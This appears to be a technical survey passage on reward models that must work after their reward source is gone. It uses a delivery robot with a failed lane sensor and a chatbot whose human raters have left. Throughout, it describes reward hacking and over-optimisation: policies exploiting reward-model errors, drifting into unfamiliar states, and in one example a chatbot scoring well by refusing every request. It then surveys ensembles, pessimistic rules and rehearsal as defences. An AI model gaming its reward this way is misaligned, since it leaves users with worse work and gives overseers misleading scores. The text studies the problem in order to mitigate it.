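The robot's lane-keeping scores come mostly from slow driving in the middle of the lane. Suppose it spent 1% of that time close to the marking, and the reward model is off by 1 there and perfect everywhere else. The average error on the old recordings is then 0.01, which looks excellent. After training for speed, the robot spends half its time close to the marking, and the average error rises to 0.5 even though the reward model has not changed.

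*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation bound that uses average errors. It has one term for the model's error and a second for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. A small test error reduces only the first term.

CORe3's random preferences reduce this problem but can't remove it, because finding a compromise between lane-keeping and speed requires trying manoeuvres that were rare when the sensor worked. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot, which watered cacti as if they were ordinary plants, had the same difficulty with unfamiliar states.

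### Training towards the model's mistakes

A policy can also do worse than random exploration of new states would suggest, because training favours whatever the model overrates. Suppose ten manoeuvres each have a true reward of 0.8, and the model's prediction for each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The robot picks the manoeuvre with the highest prediction, which is overrated about 999 times in a thousand. The predicted reward is then 0.9, but the robot earns 0.8. If the true rewards also differ, the robot may choose a worse manoeuvre because the model overrates it more.

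A fixed reward model repeats the same mistake each time the robot returns to the same state, so its errors behave like a bias, and more practice doesn't average them away. Timor and colleagues prove that independent, zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves a basic policy-gradient method correct on average, and that extra rollouts reduce the noise's effect. A systematic bias remains however many rollouts the agent uses, unless it affects all policies equally.

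The best-known measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained a language model to score well on these, and checked its answers with the gold model. They found *reward over-optimisation*, in which the gold score first rose and then fell while the score under the smaller model kept rising.

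In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects one. The gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original policy's. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, all the improvement has gone.

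Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so long after extra length has stopped helping. Under simple assumptions, they show that selecting for random errors would only make the true gain smaller than the predicted one, so it can't explain the fall by itself. If true scores had a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 0.25, for example, 80% of the predicted gain would be real.

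Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Fresh labels also help, because they cover the answers that the policy now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation has since appeared across many training methods and model sizes, and also describes diminishing gains from retraining. The robot's engineers can't collect fresh labels for another round once the lane sensor has failed.

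More recent work suggests how far a fixed set of labels can go. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simplified problem in which a policy chooses among possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the original policy. The spread of true rewards is σ, and p is here the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit.

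Extra labels raise the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model acting as the raters, the best true reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well.

Neither formula gives a stopping point for the delivery robot's training, because the robot makes a long series of decisions and learns from numerical scores. But the general lesson probably still applies, so the lane-keeping scores can support only a limited change in driving, and training for speed may require a larger one.

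CORe3 showed no such collapse in Hopper, so over-optimisation is not inevitable, but that benchmark was a short test compared with years of driving.

### A reward model that changes after its rewards stop

So far, the reward model has stayed the same while the policy changed. In CORe3, the reward model can change too, because the frozen lane-keeping head reads features from a shared body that continues to learn.

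Suppose the body represents a safe distance from the marking as 0.5, and the lane-keeping head doubles this to predict a reward of 1. During speed training, the body starts representing the same distance as 0.4. The speed head adjusts because its errors are part of the loss. The lane-keeping head still doubles its input, so it now predicts 0.8. With γ = 0.9, this extra error of 0.2 raises the limit on lost return by 4, out of a possible 10.

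CORe3's next-state head gives some protection, because the road's dynamics haven't changed and the network's body must still encode the robot's position to predict the next state. But the form of that encoding can change, and a frozen head will then give wrong predictions. The reward head in Nijjer's experiments adapted to such drift by training on stored rewards, but CORe3 keeps no rewards from earlier tasks.

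Li and colleagues report that updating only the current heads did not make their reward model less accurate. But their benchmarks may understate the risk. In Grid, Ant and Hopper, each objective had true rewards in two of the five tasks on average, and when an objective returned, its head could train on true rewards again. If a lane sensor dies, its true rewards never return, so the head cannot retrain on them.

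The simplest protection is to copy the whole reward model, including its body, when the sensor fails and never train the copy. The copy then always gives the same prediction for the same input, which prevents drift. In a Dreamer-type agent, it must include the same parts that a frozen actor needs. Copying doesn't help with unfamiliar states or with mistakes that the policy exploits.

### Checking the model without its reward source

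A frozen copy also makes drift easy to detect. The engineers can run the copy and the current model on the same new driving data and compare their predictions, without needing the true rewards. Any difference comes from later training. The comparison won't reveal an old mistake that both models share.

To find old mistakes, the engineers need true scores that the model hasn't trained on. They can set aside some scored recordings before the sensor fails and test the model on them regularly. If the model gets all of 300 independent examples right, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such driving is below 1%. Random recordings would mostly show the car in the middle of the lane, so the engineers should add near misses, fast bends and deliberate lane departures.

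Even a well-chosen test set can't show how good a policy the model will train. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a clear exception among language models that judge stories. On a fixed test set, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with a large reference model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges trained better story writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

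One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 83.2% of the test pairs, up from 60.0% before its training. The writer it trained reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that same point in training, a writer trained by the original, less accurate judge was rated 542. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The reference was also a trained model, not a panel of readers. Still, the result shows that a judge with a better test score can train a writer that ends up worse.

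A better check uses the robot's current driving. The sensor no longer works, but people can still judge from camera images whether the robot is in its lane. For a given policy, the gap between predicted and true return is the average reward error on its own driving, with later steps discounted, divided by 1−γ. The engineers can therefore estimate the gap from these judgments without knowing the largest reward error across all situations.

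Suppose they label 100 moments from separate trips, sampling later steps less often. The model predicts 0.95 on average, and the labels average 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the model overstates the robot's return by about 1.5. With a sample this size, that estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.8 either way, but the gap is still large enough to show that something is wrong. The check can't find good manoeuvres that the model underrates, because the robot avoids them.

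Labels are most useful where the policy is likely to exploit a mistake in the reward model. The engineers could search for manoeuvres with unusually high predicted rewards and have a person inspect those first. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends adversarial prompts and calibration checks alongside held-out human judgements. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also help engineers choose what to inspect.

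Some faults lie in the training code, and a test with a known answer can expose them. While building the comparison with copied real episodes, Nijjer paired each recorded state with an action from the wrong time step, so the actor lost skills when it copied its own successes. Nijjer caught the error by testing whether copying a skill's successful episodes preserved the skill, as it should.

The most informative check has to happen before the sensor fails. The engineers can hide the lane-keeping scores from the robot for a few weeks, train it with predicted rewards, and keep recording the true scores for themselves. This measures the loss of competence directly, with all the sources of error acting together. If lane-keeping gets worse, they can use the working sensor to collect more scores from the driving where the model's predictions were wrong.

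## What ensembles add, and what they cannot

Before the lane sensor fails, the engineers could train five reward models instead of one. Models trained separately on the same prediction problem form an *ensemble*, which the robot can use in three ways. It can train on the average of the predictions, which cancels some of their random errors. It can train on a deliberately low estimate, so that it doesn't pursue rewards on which the predictions differ. Or it can receive a bonus for exploring where the predictions differ. The last two have opposite effects, so the engineers have to decide whether the robot should avoid manoeuvres with uncertain rewards or try them.

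### Averaging out random error

Suppose each of M models makes errors with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is Mσ² + M(M−1)ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the error variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\rho\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, extra models soon stop helping:

| Models | Variance, ρ = 0.5 | Variance, independent errors | Typical error if σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 |
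|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.60σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.55σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.074 |
| No limit | 0.50σ² | 0 | 0.071 |

Five models with this correlation are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) found that four models that score answers were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake in that model looks like a mistake shared by all four.

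Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much a search can exploit the remaining error. If an agent picks the best-scored of K options and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chosen option is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v is the error variance of the ensemble's average. For a robot choosing among 32 manoeuvres with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 0.26 with one model and 0.20 with either five or ten.

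The only direct evidence for reward-model rehearsal comes from CORe3, which uses an ensemble to make its reward model more robust. Li and colleagues varied the ensemble's size in the Hopper environment. Five models gave the highest hypervolume and the lowest sparsity, ten did about as well, and fewer than five did worse. They consider five enough because more models slow training.

This result doesn't show how correlated the errors were, because going from five models to ten adds little even when errors are independent. It also comes from a single benchmark, where hypervolume varied widely between runs for several methods. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models disagreed more where their predictions for vanished objectives were wrong. That test would be easy to run in a simulator, which can still calculate the true rewards after hiding them from the agent.

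Averaging might also reduce the drift in a reward model whose shared body keeps training. If each model in the ensemble has its own body, the drifts may go in different directions and partly cancel. Nobody appears to have measured this either.

### Low estimates for doubtful rewards

An average can still be too high if one or two models are badly wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more pessimistic rules. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest prediction. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models:

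$$\hat R = \text{mean}_i(\hat R_i) - \lambda\,\text{variance}_i(\hat R_i)$$

Suppose five reward models score two manoeuvres for lane-keeping, and λ is 0.5:

| Manoeuvre | Predictions | Average | Variance-penalised | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive close to the marking | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Swerve around a parked van | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.2 |

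Averaging the predictions selects the swerve, while both pessimistic rules select the familiar manoeuvre. The pessimistic choice prevents a mistake if the model that predicted 0.2 is right, but makes the robot miss a good manoeuvre if the other four are right.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on reward over-optimisation in language models, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble chose one. This improved the gold score by up to about 30% over the average result for a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. With these noisy labels, plain averaging still led to over-optimisation,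 but neither pessimistic rule did.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

The experiment also shows how the variance penalty works. With noisy labels, disagreement between the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with the penalty. Training on the average evidently moved the policy towards answers that some of the models overrated.

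Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-\hat R_i/\beta}\right)$$

When β is very large, this gives the average, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest prediction. In between, it is close to the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance, and the two are equal if the predicted rewards follow a normal distribution. With β = 1, the swerve scores 0.76, almost the same as under the variance penalty.

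However, five predictions are too few to estimate a variance well. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical error of about 71% of the true variance, and the same formula gives 47% for ten models. They also point out that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, and got widely varying scores for the same answer. In a simulated choice between three options, a policy that ignored the uncertainty of its reward estimates did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took the uncertainty into account. In both the simulation and the paper's theory, the errors were independent and averaged zero, so the models had no mistakes in common.

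Researchers have since applied similar rules in other settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement between several value estimates in grid worlds and continuous control tasks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes an ensemble of language models that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and uses the lowest reward that any of them implies.

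### Disagreement as a reason to explore

One variant of Continual-Dreamer, the world-model agent that keeps a random sample of all its past experience, rewards disagreement among an ensemble of models. Each model predicts the next latent state, and the agent adds the variance of these predictions to the predicted task reward. The actor learns in imagination to seek states that the world model predicts poorly, then visits them in the real environment and collects the data the model lacks.

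*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* reports that DreamerV2's average final score on the three MiniGrid tasks was 0.46 with the bonus and 0.72 without it. However, the paper describes learning as faster with the bonus.

On four MiniHack tasks, the effect of the bonus depended on how the agent managed its buffer. When half of each batch was drawn mainly from recent experience, the agent without the bonus forgot more but performed about as well overall. With the bonus, it performed worse and forgot more. Storing the episodes least like those already in the buffer raised performance without the bonus and lowered it with the bonus. Using disagreement to decide which stored episodes to replay most often led to poor performance and a lot of forgetting.

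A bonus of this kind makes sense for movement because each visit provides the true next state. The models train on it, their predictions converge, and the bonus shrinks. If the lane sensor were dead and the robot visited manoeuvres because its reward models disagreed about lane-keeping, it would receive no score to train those models on, and it could keep returning to the same doubtful manoeuvres.

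The engineers should therefore change how they use disagreement when the sensor fails. Let m be the average prediction and s the spread between models. The robot can train on

$$m + c\,s$$

with a positive c while the sensor works, to collect scores where they are most informative, and a negative c afterwards.

Even before the failure, the engineers shouldn't rely on ensemble disagreement alone to choose what to score. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language-model reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, which found that choosing examples this way was no better than choosing them at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

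### Why models can agree and be wrong

Suppose the robot now drives through roadworks, where yellow lines temporarily replace the white ones. The old sensor would have scored the robot by the yellow lines, but there were no roadworks during the months when it worked. A very simple reward model shows what can happen:

$$\hat r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here x₁ is 1 if the robot is between the white lines, and x₂ is 1 if it is outside the yellow ones. The correct weights are 1 and −1, so a robot that is between the white lines but outside the yellow ones should score 0.

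Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. In all the recordings x₂ is 0, so training on the scores never changes w₂, however many recordings there are. The predictions for the roadworks then depend on how the engineers set up the ensemble:

| Set-up of the five models | Final values of w₂ | Predictions | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights | 0 in every model | 1.0 in every model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
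| Different starting weights | −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Different starting weights, with weight decay | Near 0 in every model | About 1.0 in every model | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it removes differences that the data don't support. In two of the three set-ups, the models agree almost perfectly on a score that is wrong by 1.

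With different starting weights and no weight decay, the models do disagree, so the engineers can tell that the situation is unfamiliar. But the disagreement comes from the random starting weights and contains no information about yellow lines. If the robot could also take a familiar route worth 0.8, a rule that uses the lowest prediction would choose that route. The variance of the predictions is 0.04, so the penalised rule would choose it only with a λ above 5, ten times the value in the earlier example.

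A deep network is more complicated and might treat yellow lines much like white ones. But the recordings don't determine the right answer, so the network's prediction depends on its design, starting weights and training, most of which the models in an ensemble usually share. Different starting weights can still provide useful caution. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot made fewer mistakes with an unfamiliar plant when it optimised for the worst of ten reward models.

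Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much a reward model depends on the pretrained network it starts from. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on new data similar to the training data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

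Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were usually more reliable than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, another large reward model scored the summaries chosen by a single reward model higher than those of the original policy in 85.3% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output heads did about as well as three full reward models. This would make sense if full models that start from the same pretrained network add little diversity.

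Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that survived in the pretraining ensembles:

- Assistants trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of their answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

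The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, so every model learned to reward both. Training then pushed the policy's summaries far beyond the lengths in the data, and all the models kept giving higher scores. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases near the training data, but Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

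Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that when a policy is trained on the average of n reward models, its true reward approaches a limit as n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models' errors average out to zero, that limit is what training on the true reward would achieve, but if the models share a bias, it is what training on the biased reward would achieve. Averaging a thousand copies of the roadworks model would therefore not correct the robot's error.

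Disagreement among the models can't reveal a shared error either. If five models all predict a lane-keeping score near 0.95, the true score may be 0.95 or it may be 0. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, the models' scores alone can't distinguish a shared error from a real difference in quality. Their formulas also show that the models disagree less as averaging becomes less effective. In an ensemble of five, as the correlation ρ between the models' errors rises from 0 to 1, the expected disagreement falls from 0.8σ² to zero, while the error variance of the average rises from 0.2σ² to σ².

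An experiment with real models found a modest benefit from ensembles. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and reward models chose between them. Averaging the scores of five reward models led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model, and overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate rules, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, clearly chose better answers than averaging. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the reward models had few correct answers to choose from.

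In the roadworks, it would be better to base pessimism on what the data covers than on how much the models disagree. Kazemipour and colleagues use a rule that assumes the worst about rewards the agent can never observe. This rule would give every manoeuvre in the roadworks a lane-keeping score of 0, even if all five models predicted 1. With camera images, the engineers would need to measure how far each image is from those the sensor scored. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly recommend research on uncertainty estimates that account for this distance.

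This would keep the robot out of the roadworks when it has another route. If it has to drive through them, everything there scores 0, so it would choose a side of the yellow line by speed alone. Information about which side is better has to come from outside the ensemble, for example from a person who labels a few camera images of the roadworks.

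## Language models after the raters have gone

Suppose a company hires people for three months to compare pairs of chatbot answers and pick the less harmful one. It trains a reward model on their choices, then trains the chatbot to score well on that model. After the contract ends, the next round of training rewards only code that passes its tests. The company still wants harmless answers but receives no new ratings, which is the same problem as lane-keeping after the sensor failed.

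Post-training is the work done on a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes it as a series of stages, each of which can erode what earlier ones established. It typically starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from human preferences or automatic checks.

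Raters who compare answers don't supply a score, so the reward model has to infer one. The usual loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat R(x, y_w) - \hat R(x, y_l)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that raters prefer the first 73% of the time. Only the difference counts, so the scores have no natural zero, and the company has to decide how many points of harmlessness a passed test is worth.

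Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, notes that developers can reuse a trained reward model across tasks, whereas a rule such as "the code passes its tests" usually works for only one task. But reward models need costly preference data.

### Ways to keep the old objective

The company has four main options:

| Option | What the company must keep | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old reward model in the training mix | The reward model, and prompts that test harmlessness | The chatbot may exploit the model's mistakes |
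| Replay stored prompts and answers | Old conversations | They cover only past requests, and privacy rules may forbid keeping them |
| Have the chatbot write its own rehearsal examples | A copy of the earlier chatbot | The examples repeat its mistakes |
| Hold the chatbot close to an earlier version | The old weights or output probabilities | New learning may suffer |

Keeping the reward model is the closest equivalent of CORe3. The chatbot writes new answers, tests score the code, and the old reward model scores harmlessness. Prompts correspond to the road here, and coding prompts resemble the warehouse without lanes.

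Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If five answers to a coding prompt all score 0.98 for harmlessness, subtracting the average leaves zero, and the chatbot learns nothing from the harmlessness score. Five answers to a request for help with a burglary might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, so training encourages the best answers, which end up at 0.3, and discourages the worst, which end up at −0.4. The company therefore has to keep difficult prompts as well as the reward model.

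It also has the over-optimisation problem described earlier. A chatbot that refuses every request might score very well, and an ensemble wouldn't help if all its members gave refusals high scores.

### Human feedback in two instalments

In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earlier experiments on continual learning from human feedback. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other topics, such as travel and cooking. Each stage had its own human comparisons, and they assumed that the first stage's data were unavailable during the second.

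The reward model's own accuracy on the relationship comparisons fell from 74.4% after the first stage to 69.7% after ordinary training on the second. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. With a penalty on changes to important weights, accuracy fell only to 72.0%. A company that updates its reward model with ratings for a new objective has the same reason as the robot's engineers to freeze a copy of the old one.

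To protect the policy, CPPO modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It adds a penalty on the squared change in each summary's log-probability since the previous stage. Each summary also gets two weights, one for learning from its reward and one for this retention penalty:

| Summary | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, with a high reward | Raised | Raised |
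| Likely, with a low reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Unlikely, with a high reward | Raised | Lowered |
| Unlikely, with a low reward | Lowered | Lowered |

Anything in between keeps normal weights. The scheme preserves habits that earn reward and lets the others change.

A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the results. During the second stage, the score on relationship posts fell by 0.080 with PPO and rose by 0.161 with the better-scoring version of CPPO. The final scores on all posts were 2.61 for PPO and 3.21 for CPPO. But CPPO already led by 3.18 to 2.63 after the first stage, when there was nothing to forget, so most of its final lead comes from generally better training. Forgetting was mild even with PPO, which lost about 7% of its first-stage gain from reinforcement learning.

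CPPO trains against a learned reward, but that reward is based on new human comparisons at each stage, and the chatbot never trains on the old posts again. Zhang and colleagues were also addressing a different problem. Their opening example is the change in public attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the reward has been revised and rehearsing the old one would be a mistake.

A follow-up by Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, replays a small set of stored prompts with ranked answers. For each prompt, it calculates how the probability should be divided among the stored answers:

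$$P^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{A(y)/\beta}$$

Here π_old is the policy before that task, A(y) is a bounded score based on the human ranking, and β controls how strongly the ranking affects the target. Suppose the earlier chatbot was equally likely to refuse the burglary request or help with it, and the scores are 0.5 for refusing and −0.5 for helping. With β = 0.5, the target is 88% for refusing and 12% for helping. Because the scores are bounded, the target never reaches 100%, which helps keep the answers varied.

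During later tasks, COPR compares the chatbot's probabilities with these stored targets. If the error on an old task rises above its level at the start of the current task, COPR increases the weight on the old task's penalty until the error falls. The paper reports results comparable to retraining on all the preferences. COPR rehearses stored targets in a language model, much as Poole and colleagues rehearsed stored values in DQNs. It can keep old preferences about stored answers, but it cannot score an answer that nobody ranked.

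### Rehearsal examples that the model writes itself

A language model is also a generator, so it can do pseudo-rehearsal without a second network. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, did this in three steps:

1. The original model, before any fine-tuning, sees two examples of an old task and writes new ones in the same style.
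2. The latest model rewrites the answers, so that they reflect what it has learned since.
3. The researchers sort the results into 20 clusters and keep examples near the centre of each.

The original model does the first step because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The method still needs a few real examples. The researchers used 1% of the training data, though they say handwritten examples would also work.

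They tested it with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sequences of tasks such as question answering, summarisation and translation. The scores measure overlap with reference answers, out of 100, and the five-task figures average three task orders:

| Rehearsal | Final score, 5 tasks | Backward transfer, 5 tasks | Final score, 10 tasks | Backward transfer, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | −42.4 | 17.3 | −53.6 |
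| 1% of old data | 49.7 | −4.0 | 60.6 | −5.7 |
| 10% of old data | 50.3 | −3.0 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Self-written examples | 52.2 | −0.8 | 63.2 | −1.6 |
| All tasks trained together | 53.1 | – | 64.7 | – |

Surprisingly, self-written examples beat real ones, possibly because the model would have produced the rewritten answers anyway, so training on them changes the model less. To rehearse harmlessness, the original model would write dangerous requests and the current chatbot would write the refusals. If the chatbot had already started to comply with some of these requests, rehearsal would preserve that compliance too. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly reconstructs missing instruction data from the base model and mixes them with the new data.

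In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) dropped the examples and gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama chatbot only the marker that begins a text. It produced scientific abstracts, stories and computer code much like its original training data. While the chatbot learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, a KL penalty kept its predictions on these texts close to what they had been. This almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well with text from another model's training data. When the chatbot instead trained on that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no rehearsal, perhaps because it had to learn a new kind of text as well as Verilog.

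No choice of rehearsal text can fully protect a model's old skills when it has almost no spare capacity for new ones. Marek and colleagues brought a tiny model to this point by training it on 17,000 tokens (word pieces) per weight. It could then improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish with the same penalty and kept its English.

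The result may not carry over to refusals. The generated texts resemble web pages and papers, with few conversations where someone asks for something dangerous. The researchers tested knowledge, not safety. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-written text would protect a chatbot during reasoning training.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

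Perhaps the company needs no rehearsal if the coding stage uses reinforcement learning. Several studies have found that it damages old abilities much less than SFT does. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained chatbots on one task and measured the average change on others. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, in percentage points:

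| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
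| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning, in models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and incorrectly the other 30%. Reinforcement learning can make it always correct by moving only the 30% of probability on wrong answers. SFT has to move 90% if all the example answers are in style B.

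Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the size of this shift, measured as the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, predicts forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. With language models, it explained 71%. When the researchers used SFT to train the small network on the correct labels closest to what it already produced, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

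Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests, and SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

Two papers from 2026 challenge this account in opposite ways. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of SFT's forgetting comes from poor settings. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the model's gain in new skill by 1.03 percentage points but also reduced its loss of old skills by 9.27 points. In the Llama general-knowledge test, where Chen and colleagues had found their largest loss, SFT with other settings matched GRPO with essentially no forgetting.

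Tuning doesn't close the gap in every case. Joshi and colleagues mostly compare SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy form of learning from examples. At the best trade-off between old and new skills, SFT did about as well as self-distillation on science and tool use. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points in the new skill and lost 9.9 in old ones, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs, so careless tuning is a less convincing explanation of their result.

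From the other side, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. They trained Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. These are average accuracies for the 4-billion-parameter version:

| Method | Just after learning each task | At the end | Difference |
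|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO (a newer relative of GRPO) | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO (their own method) | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

So reinforcement learning does cause forgetting, but even in this paper SFT caused the most. The averages also don't show how severe the forgetting was on navigation, where the model trained with GRPO ended at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training.

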